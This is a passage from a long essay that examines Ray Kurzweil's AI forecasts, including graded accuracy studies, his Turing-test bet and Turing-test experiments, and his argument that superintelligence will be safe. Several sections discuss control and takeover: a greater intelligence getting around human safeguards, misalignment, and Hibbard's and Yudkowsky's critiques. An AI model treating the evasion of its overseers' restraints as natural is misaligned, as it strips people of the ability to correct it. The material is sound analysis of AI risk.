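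This affects the 2045 date more than the 2029 one. Human-level AI needs computers and software, but merging with it also requires nanobots that can work safely inside a living brain. Kurzweil expects practical nanobots by about 2030 based on a separate trend, in which the size of technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. That trend covers how small a device engineers can build, but not how long they would need to design a robot that survives in the bloodstream or to show that billions of them do no harm there.

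## How accurate have his forecasts been?

Kurzweil has published dated forecasts since 1990, and many of those dates have passed. His admirers usually put his accuracy at 86%, which is Kurzweil's own figure. Two groups of volunteers who graded the same predictions arrived at 42% and 30%.

### Where the 86% comes from

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He therefore rated 127, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct.

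The figure therefore covers one target year in one book, which also made predictions for 2019, 2029 and 2099. People who repeat the figure often leave this out. *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who described the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's", as if he had made no others.

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within another year or two. For example, he had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one to start work in 2012. He argues that he gave his dates by the decade, and that his critics had said his predictions were off by decades or centuries, or would never come true. This is a reasonable defence of a long-range forecast, and counting these predictions as correct adds only eight percentage points to his score.

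How he interprets his predictions matters more. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct because music players, cameras and phones outnumbered laptops. He says the full prediction shows he meant devices that make phone calls, access the Web, monitor the body and give directions, but few cameras or music players of 2009 did any of those things. He also marked as correct a prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, with evidence that included music players clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He counted the printer on the desk and pointed out that new processors had several cores to support his prediction that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies.

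The number of predictions is also a matter of judgement. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, together 94% of the total.

### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies predictions about AI, organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. He published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work, making 531 assessments in total. One of them marked all 172 statements and another marked ten.

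*Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* describes the method. Each volunteer assessed the predictions in a random order, so nobody could pick the easy ones. Armstrong allowed the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers to interpret vague words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, to give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity, and not to mark a prediction down for being obvious.

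The volunteers judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight, however many statements they had judged, made little difference. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where people earned points for voluntary work, judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

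In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Graders | Target year | Statements | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% (partially correct) |
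| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% (undecided) |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% (undecided) |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% (undecided) |

Neither Kurzweil's leniency about dates nor his use of partial credit can explain the gap for 2009. Armstrong allowed extra time too, and if Kurzweil's "partially correct" means roughly what the volunteers meant by "weakly true", the fair comparison is between their 42% and his 98%.

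Readers commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* offered better explanations. One noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a product "common" once anyone can buy it, whereas most people wait until they are no longer surprised to see one. Another pointed out that dividing the text into more statements can count the same failure several times. If three statements depend on a fourth that is false, Armstrong would count four misses where Kurzweil might count one. A third suggestion, which favours Kurzweil, is that volunteers may mark true statements as false because they don't know how far some technologies have spread.

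None of these percentages accounts for how hard the predictions were to make. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gave him one out of two, but almost anyone could have predicted the second. Armstrong argues that even 30% is well above chance, since many of the statements were quite specific. That is probably right, but nobody has established what another well-informed forecaster would have scored in 1999, so the percentages cannot show how much Kurzweil's method adds to ordinary technical knowledge.

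### Software on time, bodies and materials late

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he gets the events right and the dates wrong. But some of his forecasts were late by much more than others, so the dates can't all be corrected by adding a fixed number of years or by multiplying the time he allowed by a fixed factor. If he were consistently ten years early, most of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 would come true by 2029. If change took twice as long as he expects, they would come true by 2039, and his 1999 predictions for 2029 would come true in 2059.

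In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software. By 2019 people could hold a conversation through a translation app or read live captions of speech, as he had forecast, though the apps used different methods from those in use in 1999. In the same set of predictions, he said chips would be made of carbon nanotubes, but they are still made of silicon. He also said that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into the eye, and that a simulated sense of touch would be widely available and "fully convincing". Every volunteer who graded either claim marked it false.

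Kurzweil explains some failures by limiting his law of accelerating returns to information technologies. In 2010, he answered a joke about the missing eight-bladed razor by saying that razors were "not (yet) an information technology". This explanation does not cover his forecasts in medicine, because he applied the law to medicine too. He argued that the genome had turned biology into software, and that the simulators used to test treatments were doubling in scale and precision every year.

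Kurzweil expected medicine to be able to overcome most major diseases during the 2010s, but heart disease and cancer are still the leading causes of death. The cost of reading a genome did fall about as fast as he expected, but treatments based on that knowledge still need years of human trials, which have not become any faster. Nanotechnology is also about a decade behind his schedule.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

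The forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 comes with a written procedure for settling it. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor $20,000 that the forecast would come true. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager as the first of its Long Bets. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor stressed in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person.

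*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of the bet. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his nominee, and someone in between. It appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge exchanges text messages with each foil and with the computer for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The foils and the computer all try to seem human and may invent life stories. The people involved must have no implants or other enhancements beyond those of 2001.

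For the computer to pass, at least two of the three judges must declare it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the human foils.

The ranking requirement is harder than it looks. To be reasonably sure of winning the bet for Kurzweil, a computer would have to seem more human than the people it is ranked against. Suppose it imitates people so well that the judges can only rank the candidates at random. Its median rank would be 3 or 4 in half of trials, and it would always pass those. It would also pass with a median of 2 in another sixteenth of trials, depending on how the judges ranked the foils. That makes 9 trials in 16, or 56%. A session consists of at least three trials, and the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass all three,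 a perfect imitation would succeed only 18% of the time.

The bet remains open until the end of 2029. Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when the organisers of a much easier contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and expected a long run of dubious claims before any program really passed.

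### What the short tests have shown

The best evidence so far comes from shorter experiments. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, in 73% of games when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% without that persona. To check that interrogators were paying enough attention to catch a weak imitation, Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators mistook it for the person in only 23% of games.

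| | Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both at once |
| Candidates | One computer, three people | One computer, one person |
| Judges | Three, whom a committee selects | Students and online participants |
| To pass | Two of three judges call it human, and its median rank matches or beats two people's | Judges do no better than chance at picking the person |

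GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people it competed with, which is what the bet's ranking measures. But a typical game contained only eight messages. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or tried a standard trick, such as telling the machine to ignore its instructions. Kurzweil wants judges who know such weaknesses and have hours to explore them.

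Other studies disagree about how much a better judge would matter. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that longer conversations help judges spot the machine, and cites a small experiment with seven-minute chats in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine cases out of ten. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points to evidence that judges with more experience of language models identify them more often, so machines may pass less often as judges learn what to ask. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often.

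*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish experiment from May 2026 that extended the result to a much less widely spoken language. The experiment had 36 participants and was again short, requiring judges to complete only three rounds of questioning. These experiments make a win for Kurzweil plausible, but two hours with a determined judge is 24 times as long as five minutes with a casual one and gives a machine far more chances to contradict itself.

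### Where the 2029 forecast stands

Forecasters mostly expect Kurzweil to win the bet, or to miss narrowly. Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus. By October 2025, 525 users had answered, and their combined estimate was 85%. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. It pays out only if the Long Now Foundation declares him the winner.

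On a related question, Metaculus forecasters predict when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. In October 2025 their median answer was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median implies only a little more than a 50% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, which is closer to Manifold's 60% than to the 85% on the bet itself. All these estimates are about a year old, and the probabilities may now be too low because newer models have overtaken the ones forecasters had in mind.

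The forecast looks less secure if 2029 has to bring AGI. On the same Metaculus page, forecasters gave a 13% chance that before 2030 an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months of being told to. Few people could do this either, but it tests whether a system can plan, buy, sell and recover from mistakes in the real world, which a conversation does not. On another question, forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but parity could arrive by then and still come several years later than Kurzweil predicted.

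CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge University, notes that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. So Kurzweil may win his bet in 2029 without settling the argument about AGI. A system could also do most intellectual work and still fail a two-hour chat test, perhaps because it knows too much to pass as human.

Even if Kurzweil's forecast narrowly missed, it would compare well with others made in 1999. He made this point in 2010 with a film he was about to release, in which a computer character named Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins their bet, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct. His 1999 forecast of 2029 would be off by four years over a span of 34. Experts at a Stanford conference he recalls gave an average estimate of a hundred years, which would be off by more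 than sixty.

### Nearly right, by another route

When Kurzweil made the bet, he was counting on reverse-engineering the brain, but the machines that now come closest to winning it for him learned to converse by training on text. He had also predicted that machines would read the world's literature, which is much closer to what happened, but he did not consider this the most promising way to reach human-level intelligence.

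How much credit Kurzweil deserves depends on what he was claiming. He may have meant only that cheap enough computing would let somebody find a way, in which case the method hardly matters. If he meant that brain science would be ready in the 2020s, he was wrong, and his date is still viable because a different field made the progress. The first reading fits his law better, since the law is meant to hold whichever technology comes next. But it gives him less basis for predicting what the machines will be like. If they worked by copying the brain's methods, he would have some reason to expect recognisably human minds. He needs a separate argument to expect that of systems that reached similar abilities through another kind of training.

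### Did he pick dates he could live to see?

A more personal objection is that people who hope for technological salvation tend to predict it will come just before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kurzweil looks like a good example. He will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he expects longevity escape velocity to arrive between 2029 and 2035.

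In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used life expectancies to test whether forecasters' dates for human-level AI cluster around their own expected deaths. They found little sign of this in 95 predictions. A stronger pattern was that over a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The study also found that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. That result is separate from the one about life expectancy.

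Kurzweil's history only partly fits the suspicion that a personal motive shapes his forecasts. In 1990 he said a machine might pass the Turing test as late as 2070, when he would be 122. His 1999 forecast was for 30 years ahead, further than the usual 15 to 25, and he has not moved the date later as he has aged. In any case, a motive would not make the forecast false. The suspicion is stronger for his date for longevity escape velocity, because he has the most at stake personally in that forecast and his forecasts in medicine have done badly.

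### From dates to safety

Kurzweil's record is a good reason to take short timelines seriously. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 when most experts thought the idea absurd, and progress since then has made that date more plausible. His record is much weaker evidence that the outcome will be good, because predicting how much computing a dollar will buy doesn't require knowing whether anyone will be able to control the systems that run on it.

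Some people who know AI well now expect it to become extremely powerful on roughly Kurzweil's schedule and are frightened by this. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) describes the September 2026 resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. These are personal judgements with no better track record than Kurzweil's optimism, but they show that someone can accept his dates without accepting his conclusion that superintelligence will be safe.

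Kurzweil's record contains some evidence about social consequences. His two predictions for 2019 that Armstrong's volunteers rated most accurate were that a human underclass would remain an issue, and that privacy would remain a major political problem despite strong encryption. He was right to expect those problems to persist despite rapid technical progress. Neither prediction tests whether people can recover from a failure that threatens everyone, and no forecaster can build up a record on that, because people might not survive the first wrong forecast.

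The pattern of Kurzweil's errors is more relevant to safety than his average score. The software he predicted has tended to arrive on time, while technologies that have to work inside the body have come late. His hopes for 2045 depend on both, because he expects people to keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it. If an AI first passed the Turing test in 2033, four years later than he predicted, he could fairly call his forecast essentially correct, since he would only lose a bet. But if superintelligence arrived on schedule and the brain connection came four years late, people would spend those years alongside machines they could not keep up with.

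## Why does he expect the arrival of superintelligence to be safe?

Kurzweil thinks the arrival of superintelligence will be safe because it will come in small steps, from a civilisation that already depends on machines, and because people will have extended their own minds with the same technology. He does not expect people to control a superintelligence, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he calls intelligence "inherently impossible to control". Burden and colleagues (2023) misread him on this point in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, where they describe him as optimistic about humanity's "ability to control human-level AI".

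He makes his case in three texts. Chapter 8 of the 2005 book covers the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mainly means "strong AI", his term for AI at or above human level. In a December 2014 essay for TIME, he answered the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had warned that AI could threaten human civilisation. *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024) is an excerpt from *The Singularity is Nearer*. He never lays out the argument in order, and the most important passages are often only a paragraph long.

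### The argument in five premises

1. Change comes in steps that society can absorb. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the new technologies would result from "hundreds of small steps forward, each benign in itself". On page 420 he adds that an open market, where every step needs "market acceptance", gives technology the best chance of embodying widely held human values. In 2024 he repeats the point about the market: people will build AGI to solve real human problems, so they have strong incentives to make it beneficial.

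2. People enhance themselves along with their machines. Page 420 of the 2005 book has strong AI "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains". In 2014 he expected AI to enhance virtually everyone's mental capabilities within a decade, and in 2024 he expected brain-computer interfaces to start adding to human decision-making in the 2030s.

3. The new intelligence grows out of human civilisation and stays part of it. In 2005 he counts any nonbiological intelligence that derives from human civilisation as "still human", and concludes that AI will reflect human values "because it will be us". The essays of 2014 and 2024 both contain the sentence "We are already a human-machine civilization."

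4. Billions of people use AI, so no small group owns it. In the 2014 essay he contrasts films in which one or two people fight over "the AI" with the real world, where it is in "1 billion or 2 billion hands". By 2024 this has become partly a recommendation. He writes that people should work towards a world in which the powers of AI are widely distributed.

5. Institutions have handled earlier dangers. His examples in 2005 include the SARS epidemic, computer viruses and the rules for genetic engineering. In 2014 he adds the long decline in violence, and in 2024 the avoidance of nuclear war.

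If all five premises hold, superintelligence will not confront humanity as an outside power, because it will consist of people and products that have gradually become more capable under institutions that have coped with dangerous inventions before.

Kurzweil originally used the small steps to argue that nobody can stop these technologies. The words "each benign in itself" come from that argument. In his 2005 questions and answers, he gives the same reason for expecting religious and political objections to fail. But a step too modest to provoke resistance is also unlikely to attract much scrutiny, so small steps support his claim that the technology is inevitable better than his claim that it is safe. For safety, people also have to notice a mistake at one step and correct it before the next.

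His evidence about institutions is more detailed. In 1975, after a ten-month moratorium, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on rules for moving genes between organisms. Kurzweil wrote in 2014 that there had been no significant problems in the field, accidental or intentional, in the 39 years since. When SARS appeared in 2003, researchers sequenced the virus within 31 days, compared with fifteen years for HIV. Health authorities contained it with new diagnostic tests and old methods such as quarantine.

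He also describes the defences against computer viruses as an "immune system" that developed one response at a time, without an overall plan and in an industry with almost no regulation. He answers the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by arguing that this strengthens his case. People are more willing to release viruses that are not deadly, he says, and defenders put less effort into stopping them. He expects a far more serious response to anything that could kill many people.

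The Asilomar example is weaker than he suggests in the 2014 essay. In his 2005 book, he reports that weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and elsewhere were modifying viruses and bacteria to create new diseases, which is the intentional misuse that Asilomar was supposed to have prevented. The rules worked for scientists who wanted to follow them, so the comparison with AI depends on whether its developers will behave more like those scientists or the weapons programmes.

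### Why he gives up on control

In chapter 8, Kurzweil presents strong AI as the last in a series of dangers. He expects each new technology to defend people against the one before. Nanobots would protect people from engineered viruses, and strong AI would protect them from hostile nanobots.

He uses a calculation to explain why people could not manage the nanobots unaided. He estimates that all living matter contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that one nanobot would contain about 10⁶. A nanobot that copied itself without limit would need to make 10³⁹ copies, or about 130 doublings, to use up everything alive. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours. He thinks the destruction would actually take weeks, because the nanobots would have to travel. But if they first spread quietly around the world, using only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵, they could finish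 in fifty more doublings, or about ninety minutes. Defensive nanobots would have to be in place beforehand, and he relies on strong AI to keep them ahead of the attackers.

Strong AI is the last item in this series. In the 2005 questions and answers, an imaginary interviewer asks what will protect people from a pathological AI, and Kurzweil answers, "a yet more intelligent AI". Asked what happens if that one is unfriendly too, he replies that history favours the more intelligent civilisation, the one with the most advanced technology, and points to chapter 8 for his overall strategy. By that reasoning, an unfriendly AI would have the advantage over people if it were more intelligent than they are.

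In the chapter, Kurzweil explains why he does not expect engineered safeguards to work on a superintelligence. One proposed safeguard for nanobots is the "broadcast architecture", in which a nanobot cannot copy itself without fetching the instructions from a secure central server. This works because a nanobot is too simple to find a way around it, but an intelligent machine could. Kurzweil writes on page 424 that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser one designed.

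The 2014 essay does mention that developers could define each AI program's mission clearly and build in encryption to prevent unauthorised uses. These safeguards are aimed at people who would misuse an AI, and do not address a machine with harmful aims of its own. Kurzweil had warned in 2005 that a determined opponent could strip such protections from nanobots, and pointed out how easily people had copied protected music files.

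If people cannot restrain a superintelligence, as the statement on page 424 implies, Kurzweil's case for safety depends on it having aims they can live with. He expects AI to take its values from the society that produces it, so his main recommendation is to strengthen liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in that society now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes. He describes the strategy as "certainly not foolproof", though he also calls it the primary means people have of influencing strong AI. He expects biological and nonbiological intelligence to work closely together for a time, before a "postbiological" era in which he only hopes that human values will remain influential.

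Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed with the reasoning behind this. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he argued that engineers could design a greater intelligence so that it does not want to get around protective measures. Kurzweil's principle applies only to a machine that is trying to escape its restraints. Kurzweil needs this exception for his own strategy too, because a greater intelligence that discarded whatever a lesser one had given it would also discard the values it had absorbed from society. If it would keep those values, his principle does not rule out instilling good values by technical means. Hibbard accepts that defences against a pathological AI would be very difficult to build, but his point shows that Kurzweil has argued only against containment, which is one kind of technical strategy.

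A second difficulty is Kurzweil's reliance on the market. Earlier in the chapter he agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error. He also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a self-improving AI cannot be recalled, so its designers must "get it right the first time". But markets work by trial and error. Companies release products, customers reject some of them, and the companies try again. Kurzweil's confidence in the market therefore depends on the premise that strong AI will develop gradually, in steps small enough for people to survive a failure.

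### What he had added by 2024

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote mostly of "unfriendly" or "pathological" AI, without separating the ways it might go wrong. The 2024 book distinguishes three ways, according to a review by the Cato Institute. In misuse, an AI does what its operators intend, but they intend harm. In outer misalignment, the programmers mean well but give the AI instructions that do not match their goals. In inner misalignment, the AI learns methods of reaching its goal that cause undesirable behaviour. These distinctions make the danger easier to work on, because a remedy for one problem may not fix another. For example, a programmer who writes perfect instructions can still train a system that learns a harmful way of following them.

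The excerpt in TIME discusses misuse more than any other risk. Kurzweil argues that AI is always "dual-use". In his example, a drone that carries medicine to a hospital cut off by floods could later carry a bomb there. An AI that could stop a nuclear attack could also help to launch one. He doubts that countries will give up autonomous weapons while their enemies might keep them. He also expects military powers to race for superintelligence because it could be decisive in war, and warns that the race may lead them to neglect alignment.

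This warning weakens his argument from the market. He says that each step towards superintelligence needs market acceptance, but a military programme has to satisfy a government that wants an advantage over another government, not ordinary customers. If armed forces build the most capable systems, the market may have little influence on them, even if it rewards helpful products everywhere else.

Kurzweil discusses the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference he attended. One of them is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. He supports this aim but expects it to have limits. For example, if a Go program far better than any person explained its moves, even the world's best player would not fully understand them without enhancement. He also sees promise in research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which is meant to ensure that an AI gives people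 all the relevant information it has rather than what it predicts they want to hear.

He also puts more weight on AI as a defence. He writes that AI will create new threats but "radically enhance our ability to deal with those threats". According to the Cato review, he wants to use AI to speed up the response to epidemics, with a system that could sequence a new virus in about a day and quickly design vaccines and other countermeasures. He also thinks AI could make nuclear command systems less likely to act on a faulty sensor. These uses help against viruses, accidents and other people, but they help against a hostile superintelligence only if the defending AI is capable enough and on the human side. Kurzweil conceded the second condition in a dialogue at the end of chapter 8 of his 2005 book. His character says that strong AI will help people keep their defences ahead of malevolent nanotechnology.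 A character named after Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil's character replies, "Indeed."

In the 2024 text, Kurzweil softens the claim on page 424 but does not withdraw it. He now says people should "focus on how to make the AI systems safe and aligned", and he recommends technical research to that end. In 2005 he treated such research as useful mainly for discussion. He still thinks people will be unable to understand most of a superintelligence's decisions. He does not suggest that technical research could be enough by itself, and he still calls better governance and social institutions the most important way to keep AI safe, as he did in 2014.

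He has also become more guarded about the rest of the argument. In 2005 he wrote that he believed the market would provide the best environment for human values, but in 2024 he introduces the same idea as "one hopeful argument". His reason for saying "it will be us" has changed too. In 2005 the reason was that AI would be inside our bodies and brains. In 2024 he says AI will be us "in an important sense", because it is emerging from a deeply integrated economy. This newer reason could apply even to machines that nobody has merged with, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to share human interests, because a company also emerges from the economy and may still harm the people around it.

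### How worried he is

Kurzweil has worried about dangerous technology for longer than his reputation suggests. He says that in the mid-1980s he left engineered diseases out of his first book because he did not want to give anyone ideas. In 1998 he gave a draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease about the new technologies to the day he met Kurzweil. The two later debated in public. Kurzweil was there to speak for the benefits, but he recalls that he often spent most of his time defending Joy's claim that the dangers were real.

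In the 2005 book he ranks AI above the other dangers, calling self-replicating nanobots an existential risk and unfriendly AI "an even more compelling" one. In an interview for Lev-Ram's *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (2017), he called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks", and added that history shows technology helping people more than it hurts them. In 2024 he called himself "cautiously optimistic".

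He gives no probability of catastrophe in any of the three texts, so readers can't compare his caution directly with the estimates of more worried people. "Cautiously optimistic" could describe someone who puts the risk at 1% or at 30%, and those two people should disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to reduce it.

He does report other people's probabilities for nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of an all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half, and von Neumann had earlier thought nuclear war almost certain. Kurzweil asks which informed observer of the 1960s would have predicted forty years without a nuclear weapon being used in war. In 2024 he treats this history as evidence that people can handle superintelligence responsibly, because humanity "found the wisdom" not to use the bombs. But if Kennedy's estimate was about right,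 avoiding war also took a good deal of luck. The history shows that catastrophe is not inevitable, so Kurzweil is right to use it against fatalism, but it does not show that the risk was low.

### How the premises depend on each other

Kurzweil's five premises support three different ways in which superintelligence could turn out to be safe. He moves between them without saying so.

| How it could be safe | What it requires | If enhancement comes late |
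|---|---|---|
| The most intelligent beings are enhanced people | Gradual change, enhancement, access for everyone, institutions that keep the peace | Does not apply until enhancement arrives |
| Separate machines hold human values | AI that inherits good values, and enough time to correct errors | Could still work |
| Many AI systems limit what any one of them can do | Wide distribution, gradual change, and good values in most of the systems | Could still work, if people can tell which systems to trust |

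Enhancement and inherited values can partly substitute for each other. If people become the superintelligence, they do not need to trust a separate machine, and enhancement matters less if separate machines reliably care about people. Kurzweil's case is stronger for having both, since one might succeed where the other fails.

The substitution is only partial, because he expects the machine part of an enhanced mind to take over most of its thinking. In 2005 he predicted that nonbiological intelligence would predominate in the 2030s, and in 2024 he predicted the same for the late 2030s. In the later text he shows that "human control" is a hazy idea by asking where human decision-making will be "when our own thoughts largely use nonbiological systems", and then turns to alignment. But the question applies just as much to the merger. If added machinery does most of a person's thinking, it needs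 to share that person's values, so even successful enhancement would leave some of the alignment problem unsolved.

The case for safety through enhancement also depends on enhancement being widely distributed. Kurzweil claims that AI will reflect our values because it will be us, to which Hibbard replies, "But which of us?" Hibbard expects the wealthy and powerful to benefit first, and fears that gaps in intelligence between people could become larger than those between people and their pets.

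Kurzweil answers that information technology quickly becomes cheap. In the 2005 questions and answers, he says that a new technology takes about ten years to go from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good, and that this delay would shrink to two or three years by about 2025. If capacity doubles every year, as he assumes, a person who got an upgrade ten years early would have about a thousand times the capacity of someone who waited, while a person who got it three years early would have eight times as much. Even an eightfold gap would be a large difference in intelligence if, as Kurzweil also assumes, intelligence grows with computing capacity.

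Institutions and wide distribution would not be enough if enhancement and inherited values both failed. Institutions have dealt with viruses, bombs and criminals, none of which could outthink everyone trying to stop them. Spreading AI systems among billions of users prevents one owner from dominating everyone else, but it does not make the systems loyal to their users. It therefore does little to protect people if the systems are all more intelligent than they are and indifferent to them.

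All three routes depend on gradual change. If one system improved so fast that it far surpassed everything else, buyers would have no time to reject it, people would have no time to enhance themselves, and rival systems could not hold it back. Inherited values could still make it safe, but only if its designers had got them right on the first attempt. Yudkowsky set that standard, and Kurzweil hopes to avoid having to meet it.

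Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029, before brain-computer interfaces start to extend human thought in the 2030s. He argued in 2005 that AI would necessarily move past human level once it got there. Hawking had recommended genetic engineering to help people keep pace with AI, but Kurzweil replies in *Response to Stephen Hawking* that machines will have passed human level before the first genetically engineered generation grows up. He also argues that gene therapy for adults would not be enough, because a brain based on DNA will always be very slow compared with an AI.

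Until the brain link arrived, people would still have AI on their phones and computers, which is the sort of enhancement Kurzweil seems to have in mind in the 2014 essay. This would make them more capable, but it would not let them check the advice of a system far more intelligent than they are, as his example of the Go program shows. They would have to trust that the system's aims were good. Kurzweil could still argue that it had grown out of human civilisation and that its makers had designed it to be useful, but he could not yet say that it was us in the physical sense he meant in 2005. Safety during those years would depend on solving the alignment problem for machines that are separate from people, and he says no purely technical strategy can do that.

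## Who shared this optimism, and why did some abandon it?

Kurzweil was one of many people who looked forward to superintelligence in the 1980s and 1990s. They agreed that machines would soon outthink people but disagreed about what would happen to people afterwards, and some welcomed outcomes that Kurzweil would count as failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been among the most impatient for superintelligence, later concluded that it would kill everyone unless its makers got its goals right. He still believed that superintelligence was possible and would be powerful.

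### The Extropians and their vocabulary

Many of these people met through the Extropian movement, which the philosopher Max More helped found in the late 1980s. More's (2001) glossary of the movement's terms defines an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. The glossary also suggests how Extropians felt about caution. "Deathism" is the acceptance of death. "Disasterbation", coined by David Krieger in 1993, means fantasising about catastrophes without considering how likely they are or how to prevent them. Serious study of the dangers doesn't fit that definition, but having a rude word for worrying probably made it harder for people in the community to start such study.

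Max More did not take a good outcome for granted. In his dialogue with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he describes a version of the Singularity in which superintelligent AI immediately follows human-level AI and people have "no guaranteed place". He calls another version a surge, in which progress transforms human life quickly but without a sudden break. Kurzweil's case for safety depends on something like the surge.

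Mark Plus, another Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believed in the idea of a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted the word for a movement that would bring one about, and the Alignment Forum's entry on the term quotes his recollection that he asked Plus for ownership of it and got it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. A Singularitarian also had to want this for everyone, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everybody else behind.

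Kurzweil titled a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He used the word for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This mild definition requires no action, which makes sense if the Singularity is coming anyway.

### Moravec and Vinge

The roboticist Hans Moravec was content for machines to replace people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described human-level machines as humanity's offspring and forecast their arrival by 2010, a date that *Timeline of AI timelines* also records. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute.

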